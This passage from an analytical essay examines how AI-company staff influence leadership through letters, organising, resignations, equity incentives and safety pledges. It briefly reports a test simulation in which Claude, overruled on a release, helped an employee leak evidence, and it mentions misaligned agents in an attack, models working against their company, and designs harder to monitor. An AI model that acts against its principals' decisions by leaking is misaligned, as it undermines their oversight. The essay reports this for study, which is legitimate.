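The timing leaves some doubt about whether staff pressure changed the decision. The super PAC had expected the second $25m in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not arrived by the end of March, before the tense meeting in May. Brockman may already have had second thoughts, perhaps because of criticism from outside the company. He said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI.

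Giving up the donation was also fairly easy, since Brockman kept the money and OpenAI lost nothing. Leading the Future had another $50m from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported in October that the group was spending millions on at least 48 races for Congress. The staff had stopped one donation, but the group was still using the first $25m to help elect candidates the staff opposed.

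Transformer also disputed OpenAI's claim to be independent of the group. Lehane had advised on setting it up, and the head of an affiliated organisation had named OpenAI as one of his funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had provided any money, and OpenAI said Lehane had no current involvement. If the denials are incomplete, the June post, which some employees publicly welcomed, did more to calm staff than to change what the company was doing.

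### Who decides OpenAI's policy?

OpenAI changed its positions on state laws at about the same time. Employees had been disappointed that the company supported an Illinois bill shielding AI companies from liability. It dropped that support and endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires more transparency. It later supported a California bill on independent audits at the last minute.

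Curi reported in October that researchers and other employees said they had helped push OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers. She described a small group of elite researchers with extraordinary influence at OpenAI and other leading companies. Competition for them has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Each of these researchers has a very large C in the inequality.

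An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology".

Both accounts could be true, because researchers see the technology first. If they showed executives alarming test results and the executives changed their minds, staff would have constrained leadership through persuasion rather than threats. The accounts conflict only if OpenAI would have backed the same bills had its researchers said nothing.

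Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate. Employees like to think that their arguments mattered. OpenAI doesn't want politicians to believe that its researchers can overturn whatever its executives negotiate. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company in Washington, although a White House official called it an incredible partner.

Leading the Future, which had no AI researchers to keep happy, also softened its position. In 2025 it campaigned for federal law to override state AI laws, but in 2026 it endorsed New York's RAISE Act, and an affiliated group endorsed SB 315 after the bill had passed. This suggests that political pressure was pushing the whole industry the same way, and Curi's sources say executives had begun to see some regulation as inevitable. But if OpenAI had more influence over Leading the Future than it admitted, OpenAI's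 researchers may have indirectly changed the group's position as well as the company's.

Staff probably made OpenAI's shift faster and more visible, but it was likely anyway because of politics. They have not won a comparable change on releases or training, where the company would lose more by giving way.

### The case for organising

In September 2026 Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". Letters alone were not enough for some employees. The Irish Times reports that employees joked about losing count of how many they had signed.

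In November, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the case for going further. His main argument is that AI researchers don't need much legal protection, because companies can't easily replace them. If a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, he argues, the company will want to negotiate even if the law doesn't require it to. The researchers could start with a small informal group and would not need to win a union election.

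Two other disputes in 2026 fit his argument that scarcity matters more than numbers. More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's plan to record their computer use and train AI on it. In response, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. At Oracle, over 600 people who had already lost their jobs asked for better severance pay. The company told them to write individually, and nothing happened when they did. They had no work left to withhold, so C was close to zero.

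Alexander also thinks organising could help executives who want to be cautious. Suppose OpenAI's leadership fears that Anthropic will build a "looped transformer", a design whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor, and so wants to build one first. Staff at both companies could agree to strike if their own employer built one, and then neither company would have to fear the other doing so. A staff group could also make a company's promises more believable by threatening to protest if it broke them. He suggests demanding that companies admit the promised evaluators by a fixed date, so that any failure to do so would be obvious.

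### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for their "mutual aid or protection", even without a recognised union. Two colleagues who jointly complain about working conditions can qualify, and if they do, the company may not dismiss them for complaining.

Safety concerns are often about the public rather than the staff, and Alexander accepts that a strike over a purely public danger would not be protected. He writes that even the argument that human extinction would worsen working conditions would probably fail, because extinction would damage everything else just as much. But he argues that many safety concerns also count as workplace issues, including protection for whistleblowers, the number of people on safety teams, and AI research that could automate the researchers' own jobs.

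His plan has other legal problems. The act excludes supervisors, defined as people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. A senior researcher who runs a team may therefore have no protection, although her departure would hurt the company most. The law also generally does not protect partial strikes, in which employees refuse particular tasks but keep working and being paid. Researchers who refused to build a looped transformer but did the rest of their work would risk having no protection, as would Americans who joined a research strike like the one DeepMind staff have discussed.

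People who strike lawfully over pay or conditions remain employees even if the company has permanently replaced them, and it must normally offer them suitable jobs when they become available. The law therefore protects these strikers slightly more than Alexander suggests when he writes that a company can replace workers during a strike and then fire them because their jobs are filled.

The agreement between staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would be riskier. Alexander says that deals between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, which is broadly true when unions pursue their members' interests. But American courts have refused to protect unions that combine with employers to restrict competition. Alexander admits that his example may be on the border of legality, especially if it looked like a secret arrangement between the two chief executives. He would welcome a court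 case for the publicity, but an engineer named in the lawsuit might not.

On the five tests, the main forms of joint action compare as follows.

| | Block or delay | See the facts | Safe from removal | Reach someone who can overrule | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | No | What signatories already know | In the US, mainly if it concerns working conditions | Politicians and the public | The letter and often its signatories |
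| Informal staff group in the US | By stopping work | What members already know | For working conditions, but not for supervisors | No special route | Only what the group publishes |
| Recognised union in the UK | By striking over working conditions | Can request information for bargaining | During lawful strikes | Arbitration committee, but not on military contracts | Ballot result |

Alexander responds to most of these weaknesses by arguing that a company would not dare to dismiss dozens of irreplaceable people, whatever the law allows. That may be true of dozens, but OpenAI did dismiss three people. A group is safe to join only once it is large, so the first few members take most of the risk. They would also be organising in companies that can search their work messages, and OpenAI has asked employees to unlock their personal phones.

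Unlike a union that wins a ballot of the staff it covers, a dozen star researchers can't claim to speak for most of their colleagues. Yet on Alexander's account, they could halt a project that several thousand of those colleagues support.

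## Do dissenters have more influence by staying or by leaving?

Few dissenters have a dozen colleagues ready to walk out with them, so a person who loses an argument usually has to decide alone whether to keep arguing or resign. Resigning can cost her a great deal of unvested equity, and she can do it only once. If she stays, she keeps her access to the people who decide, but she also keeps helping a company she thinks is making a mistake.

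### The case for staying

Insiders usually see problems first. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, when no outsider could have known about the problem. A sceptic who stays can also improve decisions without winning the argument, as sincere dissenters did in the German experiments on groups.

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research imagined a company that talks about the dangers of AI but doesn't take seriously the risk that its own models will work against it. Only ten employees are really worried. They have so little influence that they must make it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them. Their safety measures can use only a little of the company's computing power, perhaps 3%. The measures can't make anyone else's work harder, or colleagues will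 undo them. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could still reduce the danger substantially, partly by collecting evidence that persuades others to do more.

The argument for staying is strongest where safety staff are scarce. One commenter on the essay, who had talked to many people leaving AI companies, usually advised them to stay if their company had very few safety researchers. He did not apply this advice to Anthropic, where many others would do the same work, so one more person adds less.

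Other contributors thought Shlegeris was too optimistic. One, drawing on experience at Google, wrote that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone else's work. Another doubted that a careless company would give ten employees worried about safety 3% of its computing power, since OpenAI had not given its Superalignment team what it had promised.

Even if Shlegeris is right, the ten employees he describes do only what leadership doesn't object to. They make the company safer but constrain its leadership only when their evidence changes an executive's mind. This kind of influence is a good reason to stay for someone who wants to do safety research, but a weaker one for someone who wants to stop a release.

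### Lending the company a good name

A dissenter who stays can also unintentionally legitimise the company's decisions, whether or not she constrains them. If a respected safety researcher works there, recruits, investors and regulators may assume that somebody careful is in charge of the risks, and they rarely learn how many arguments she has lost.

Dario Amodei confirms part of this, though he considers it a strength. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

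Jacob Coxon was one such recruit. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic was known for its work on safety, according to a summary of the interview on the Greek site reporter.gr. Anthropic's reputation for safety had therefore helped it hire someone to work on pretraining, which makes models more capable. One recruit's account is weak evidence about thousands of others, but Amodei's account suggests that Coxon's motives were common.

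Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that candidates influence companies in this way but doubts that the result is worth it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic is racing towards more powerful AI to lead by example and that this makes its competitors race too, although it could also set an example from second place. He also suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want the job. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but answers that several companies can build powerful AI anyway, so the world is safer if one of them does it carefully and gets the others to follow.

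There is less evidence that safety researchers reassure investors. Investors kept backing OpenAI after the leaders of its Superalignment team left in 2024, so they can't have thought those people essential.

Some employees who stay also voice concerns publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His statement that the company was trying lends it credibility, but his admission that it had no plan takes some away. A company that employed him only to calm regulators would not have wanted him to publish that admission.

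If a researcher's reputation helps the company recruit, her public resignation will make recruiting harder, which raises C, the harm that dissenters could do. But this gives her influence only if leadership believes she might leave. A researcher who would stay whatever the company did lends it her reputation without gaining any influence in return.

### Who is left

Resignations also change the group that stays. Suppose eight of a safety team's 20 members think a release is too dangerous and the other 12 think it acceptable. If five of the eight resign, opposition falls from 40% of the team to 20% (three of 15), although nobody has changed their mind. If the company then fills the five places with people who accept the release, opposition falls to 15%. Each remaining opponent also has two allies instead of seven.

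The largest example of dissenters leaving is the founding of Anthropic in 2021 by Amodei and other former OpenAI employees. They could write the rules of a leading AI company, which internal dissenters almost never can. But OpenAI lost several senior people who had disagreed with its leadership. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than nine in ten employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Had the Anthropic founders stayed, they would hardly have changed that proportion, though one of them might have defended the board in public or served as Altman's successor. Anthropic's progress also gives OpenAI's executives a competitive reason to hurry.

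A company loses its sceptics whether or not they leave in protest. Contributors to the discussion of Shlegeris's essay disagreed about why safety staff had left OpenAI. One counted about six who had criticised its attitude to risk as they left, while another thought most had left because they found the place unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere.

The selection effect has not removed all the worried people from these companies. In November 2026, more than two years after the 2024 departures, more than two dozen people told Axios about internal arguments over unreleased models. The companies have hired many people since the departures, and events have worried some who were calm before. Outsiders can't tell how large the effect is without surveys of the same teams before and after a resignation.

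### Resignations that changed little

Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 led to more promises than changes. That summer, Altman reaffirmed that OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. OpenAI had first made such a promise to a team that no longer existed. Altman also pointed to the removal of OpenAI's restrictive exit terms, but press coverage is a better explanation for that change than Leike's resignation.

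Two more researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a letter on 9 February warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say exactly why he was leaving, although he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. His letter did not name a decision that leadership could reverse. Later that month, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause.

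Zoë Hitzig gave more specific reasons when she resigned that week in an essay for The New York Times. She objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising and to ChatGPT's potential for manipulating users. Neither her resignation nor Sharma's led to any known change of course.

### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were not acting responsibly and were "gambling with our lives". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his claim that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately". Coxon urged staff at AI companies to demand different conditions, and suggested that slowing the race might require agreements between competitors or a temporary ban on making models more capable.

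According to insider.gr's Greek report *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Coxon thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere. But he believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Colleagues backed Coxon while still employed at Anthropic. Within a day, Hubinger had written that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees Coxon and Hubinger as giving different answers to the same dilemma. Both think the danger is real and that a company which stops alone gives the lead to a less careful one, but only Hubinger thinks this justifies continuing.

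One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". The Irish Times also reports that staff at several companies took the opportunity to press top executives for a pause. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote on Friday that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

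At a staff meeting the same week, Altman offered to slow down alongside OpenAI's rivals. He said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had safety standards that were widely recognised.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, called for slower progress and proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk supported the essay but expected research to continue at the same speed.

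The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post, paddo (2026) replies that this agreement required no sacrifice from Amodei, because he agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. paddo describes the gap between them fairly, although letting outsiders inspect a company and publish what they find does require some sacrifice.

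### The resignation or the summer's incidents?

The timing suggests that Coxon had influence. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, and OpenAI paused some training in August, but neither Amodei nor Altman publicly promised to admit embedded evaluators until four days after Coxon's posts. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Amodei's essay repeats much of Coxon's diagnosis without naming him.

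Amodei gave two other reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He thought a more capable group might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

Both companies had also been moving in this direction before Coxon left. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. In July, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman wrote on the day of Amodei's essay that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". If so, the discussions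 probably began before Coxon's posts.

Coxon said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased his fears until "eventually it kind of snapped". The attack could therefore have prompted both his resignation and Amodei's essay, even if neither influenced the other.

The incidents probably did more than the resignation to change the executives' minds. Leike and Sharma also warned publicly, but they had no event like the July attack to support their warnings, and they achieved much less. Coxon more likely affected when the executives spoke and how much they promised in public. A draft of Amodei's essay dated before 8 September would show which parts he had already planned.

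Coxon's resignation also got far more attention than earlier ones. By 13 September his first post had 169 million views, against about 6 million for Leike's announcement and 1 million for Sharma's, according to the blog paddo, which attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said. The summer's incidents and an exclusive interview in The Wall Street Journal must also have helped. Coxon had reportedly been at Anthropic only since July and did not work on safety, so the company could easily have dismissed him as a newcomer if the head of its alignment science team had not been among those who confirmed his account.

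His colleagues had held similar views before he resigned, but had mostly kept them to group chats. His resignation gave them an occasion to speak up, and what they said carried authority because they were still employees. On the five tests, leaving and staying each make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

| | Block or delay | See the facts | Safe from removal | Reach someone who can overrule | Outside record |
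|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried employee who stays | Only if her job includes that power | What her job shows her | No | Managers, sometimes the board | None unless she speaks publicly |
| Employee who has left | No | What she remembers, which soon goes out of date | Has no job to lose, but may still owe confidentiality | Politicians and the public | Her public statement |

### What the companies did next

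Anthropic largely kept its promise on evaluators. On 15 October it said six people from METR now had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

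OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four organisations fell further short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expected to deepen its own. It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

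Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. He notes that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord, signed three weeks after Coxon resigned, is therefore another possible reason for the agreements.

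Amodei's call to slow down did not immediately slow his own company. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that he published his essay during METR's assessment, so the finding partly reflects work done before the essay.

Anthropic has since taken some steps that slow its work. It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and it paused the general release of new frontier models. On 30 November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. These steps go beyond what Anthropic promised in September, but they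 came weeks after Coxon's resignation, and Amodei did not attribute them to staff pressure.

Most of the promises that depended on other people have not been fulfilled. Amodei said competitors would need an antitrust exemption from the US government before they could agree on limits. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which helps with emergencies but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Altman's offer to slow down still depends on his rivals doing the same. As for the temporary ban Coxon suggested, Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

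## How do share wealth, competition and automation change dissenters' bargaining power?

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest over several years, meaning that employees come to own them in instalments. An employee who leaves or loses her job normally forfeits any unvested shares, so she has to consider that possible loss when deciding whether to object or resign.

### Shares that have not vested

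If an employee has $4m of unvested shares and thinks that speaking against a release carries a 15% chance of dismissal, her expected loss from speaking is $600,000, plus any lost salary. Resigning in protest would cost her the whole $4m. Unvested shares therefore discourage both, but they discourage resigning much more. Her managers know this, so her threat to leave becomes less believable as the shares rise in value.

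If a quarter of the shares vest each year, she will have only $1m at stake in the final year, and the expected cost of speaking will fall to $150,000. But companies keep granting new shares to people they want to retain, so an employee whose departure would hurt the company may never have so little at stake. If the share price doubles, her $4m becomes $8m and the expected cost of speaking rises to $1.2m, although she is no more likely to lose her job.

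The same wealth has the opposite effect once she has sold the shares. She would no longer lose that money if she were dismissed, and $4m would replace a $400,000 salary for ten years, ignoring tax. This raises p, the chance that she acts on her objection, in the inequality p × C > V, unless she is now so rich that she will retire whatever leadership decides.

### What Anthropic's staff can now sell

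Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its employees a public market for their shares. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232bn, or about $44m each on average. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early hires will have $100m or more. The average is a poor guide to what a researcher who joined last year holds, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* notes that the company has not disclosed individual holdings.

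Employees can't sell everything at once because of lock-ups, agreements not to sell for a fixed period after a listing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days and the co-founders up to 365. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, which for the average holding is more than $4m before tax. Under the schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, staff can sell more at intervals from mid-December to early February, and larger amounts after the company publishes its annual results.

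A lock-up affects dissent differently from vesting. It covers former employees as well as current ones, so a researcher who resigns keeps her locked shares but must wait to sell them. Until then, she loses money if the share price falls. If a public warning about a model cut the price by 5%, Anthropic's staff would be about $11.6bn poorer on paper. A dissenter who goes public may therefore anger colleagues as well as executives.

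Staff with unsold shares also have a financial reason to side with management. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the Long-Term Benefit Trust in a dispute over delaying a model a couple of months for extra tests. Employees' special voting shares carry no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). But an employee who held $10m of ordinary shares would vote knowing how a delay might affect the price of those shares.

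Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that large financial incentives could make it harder to keep employees who care about Anthropic's mission. The company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The question may discourage some people who mainly want to get rich, but a candidate who wants the job can easily guess the answer the company wants. Anthropic may also have trouble recruiting committed critics of fast AI development. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

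### Pressure from shareholders

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, so they cannot dismiss the directors for delaying a model. But they can sell their shares, which lowers the value of the staff's pay and makes raising money more expensive for the company. Legal experts told NPR that such pressures might cloud decisions about delaying risky models.

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895bn, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8bn due within 12 months. Much of its revenue depends on how heavily customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If a model were delayed and customers switched to a competitor, the company would still have to pay for computing capacity it could not fill. This risk raises V, the value to leadership of going ahead.

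On the other hand, Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and then raised more than $100bn from the listing and a private share sale. Its executives would struggle to claim that another month of testing would bankrupt the company. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that a stronger financial position strengthened the company's resolve. He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, saying "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Employees can quote that promise back to him, although he left leadership to decide how much confidence is enough.

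### What a listed company has to disclose

A listed company must tell investors about the main risks to its business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic admitted its models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote so much about the dangers to investors and so little about those to everyone else.

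Such admissions can still help dissenters. On 2 November, Anthropic added a statement that it might "imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An employee who thinks executives are playing down the speed of progress can now cite what they told a regulator. It is unclear why Anthropic added the statement. Securities and Exchange Commission staff sometimes ask companies for more detail before a listing, but companies also make changes for their own reasons (The National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*).

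Disclosing a long list of risks can also protect the company. If Anthropic told investors that its safeguards might fail, a later failure does not by itself show that the company misled them, so Sarbanes-Oxley may not protect an employee who reports it. She has a stronger case if the failure had already happened when the company described it as only a possibility. In 2021 an American appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet on that basis, over a privacy flaw in its social network Google+ that the company had found but not disclosed.

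Listing on a stock exchange may also reduce what a company's staff can see. News that a model has failed a safety test could move the share price, and an employee who trades on it, or tips off a friend who does, risks prosecution. Listed companies therefore often limit who hears such news before they publish it. A safety researcher might not be told about another team's test that she would have heard about before the listing.

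OpenAI was still privately owned when Anthropic listed, although it had been preparing for a listing too. In September, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn from investors at a valuation of about $1.4tn. Its employees have sold shares mainly in sales the company arranges, like the one Altman's dismissal put in doubt in 2023, so leadership has considerable control over when a dissenter can sell her shares. A listing would weaken that control and bring OpenAI's staff under Sarbanes-Oxley, but they would also have to worry about the share price.

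### The careful company and its less careful rival

The argument from competition is harder for a dissenter to dismiss as greed than many other arguments against delay, because it appeals to safety. Suppose a tester asks for another month because a model's safeguards are weak. Her chief executive replies that a less careful rival will use the month to get ahead, so the delay will make the world more dangerous. He could give the same answer if she asked for a week or a year, or if she objected to a design whose reasoning people can't read.

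Evidence that AI is dangerous does not settle the dispute in a dissenter's favour, because a leader who becomes convinced that the technology could kill millions of people may conclude that it is even more important for his company to build it first.

The chief executive may be right, depending on how much the delay would help the rival. In the invented example below, the careful company has an 8% chance of causing a disaster if it rushes and gets there first, and a 5% chance if it takes an extra month and still gets there first. The rival has a 10% chance if it gets there first.

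| Invented case | Chance that the rival gets there first | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company rushes | 40% | 8.8% |
| It delays and the rival gains a little | 50% | 7.5% |
| It delays and the rival gains a lot | 90% | 9.5% |

With these figures, the delay is safer as long as the rival's chance of getting there first stays below 76%. The tester could therefore accept everything the chief executive says about the rival and still be right to ask for the month's delay. She could also point out that executives at every leading company can make the same argument about the others, but only one company can be the most careful.

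Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can build their own successors. Anthropic has since delayed training and releases without an industry agreement, which is more cautious than this reading suggests.

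In a television interview on the day of the listing, Amodei compared Anthropic to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He said the company was choosing to go at perhaps 90. That would still be 50% faster than before.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

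Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy gave dissenters a way around this argument. In 2023 the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. The tester would have had to show only that the safeguards fell short of the company's own standard, not that a pause was wise. But the pledge was never absolute, and the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

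Version 3 took effect in February 2026 and made competition central to the decision whether to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company replaced its old pledge with promises of regular risk reports and a published roadmap of its safety goals.

Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had served as Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the change to TIME, saying that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping would not have helped anyone. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME that methods for assessing danger were not keeping up with the technology. He liked the emphasis on openness, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. Little is publicly known about what Anthropic's staff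 said against the change.

The tester now has to show that the safeguards are inadequate and also that Anthropic is well ahead of its rivals. The size of that lead depends partly on models that rivals have not released, and executives probably know more about those models than she does. They also make the final judgement, so they can accept her evidence about the safeguards and still reject her conclusion.

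Employees also had no vote on the rule they relied on. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. A pledge like this constrains leaders only as long as they prefer keeping it to rewriting it. Dissenters need the pledge most, and leaders have the most reason to rewrite it, when a pause looks expensive.

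The change is defensible, however. A pledge that executives would abandon under pressure falsely reassures employees who stay because of it. It can also distort safety tests, because a tester who knows that a bad result would stop the whole company has a strong reason to look for a good one. If Anthropic honestly states that it might continue despite the danger, employees at least know what they are working on.

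### Slowing down together

If every leading company paused, none would have to fear losing to a less careful rival. But an agreement between competitors to hold back new models could break American antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price, even though the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

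This legal risk gives executives another answer to employees who ask for a pause. Executives can already say that a rival would win if the company paused alone, and the company's lawyers can object to a joint pause.

Antitrust law still leaves companies some room to act. Each can decide independently to slow down, and they can jointly ask Congress for rules that bind them all. Courts often allow competitors to agree on technical safety standards. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a joint plan. An executive who blames antitrust law for inaction is therefore more convincing if the company has asked for permission and failed to get it.

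### When models do the researchers' work

AI companies listen to their best researchers partly because those researchers are hard to replace, but the companies' models are taking over more of the work. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It also said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

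OpenAI said in September that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A company that automates 80% of its coding still needs more than 20% of its engineers, because they also decide what to build and check whether it works. But even partial automation could weaken a threat to leave. In the earlier example of engineers whose loss would cost $1bn and a release worth $200m, leadership gave way once the chance of their leaving rose above 20%. If models could do enough of the engineers' work to cut the loss to $400m, leadership would give way only once that chance rose above 50%. If the loss fell to $200m, leadership would go ahead even if the engineers were certain to leave.

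However, the people who direct the models may become more powerful. If one researcher supervises agents that do the work of 50 people, and nobody else understands her project, her resignation could stop far more work than it would have when she worked alone. Faster progress also means that an interruption of the same length holds up more work. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, a one-month interruption would prevent about as much progress as the company used to make in two months.

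Few people would hold such positions, and leadership would choose them. Automation could therefore leave a handful of researchers with great influence while making it easier to ignore a petition from 1,000 engineers. Those researchers might not share the engineers' concerns. Leadership could also depend less on them by having a second person, or a model, learn each project.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 raised a safety concern with a fictional Amodei and, after he decided to release the model anyway, helped an employee leak the evidence. This is weak evidence that AI staff would dissent in a real company, because the researchers built the scenario to test for such behaviour and told Claude to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Anthropic also regards the behaviour as a fault to reduce.

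Most of the lock-ups on Anthropic's shares will have ended by mid-May 2027, about ten months before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. If both companies automate research on that schedule, many of Anthropic's researchers will have less than a year when they can easily afford to leave and are still hard to replace.

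## Which rights would give a minority a real check, and at what cost?

Researchers who are hard to replace today could use their influence to win rights that would last after that influence is gone. Some of these rights would put almost no burden on a company, but leadership can easily get round them. Others could stop a dangerous release, but would also delay many safe ones.

### Answers, opinions and statistics

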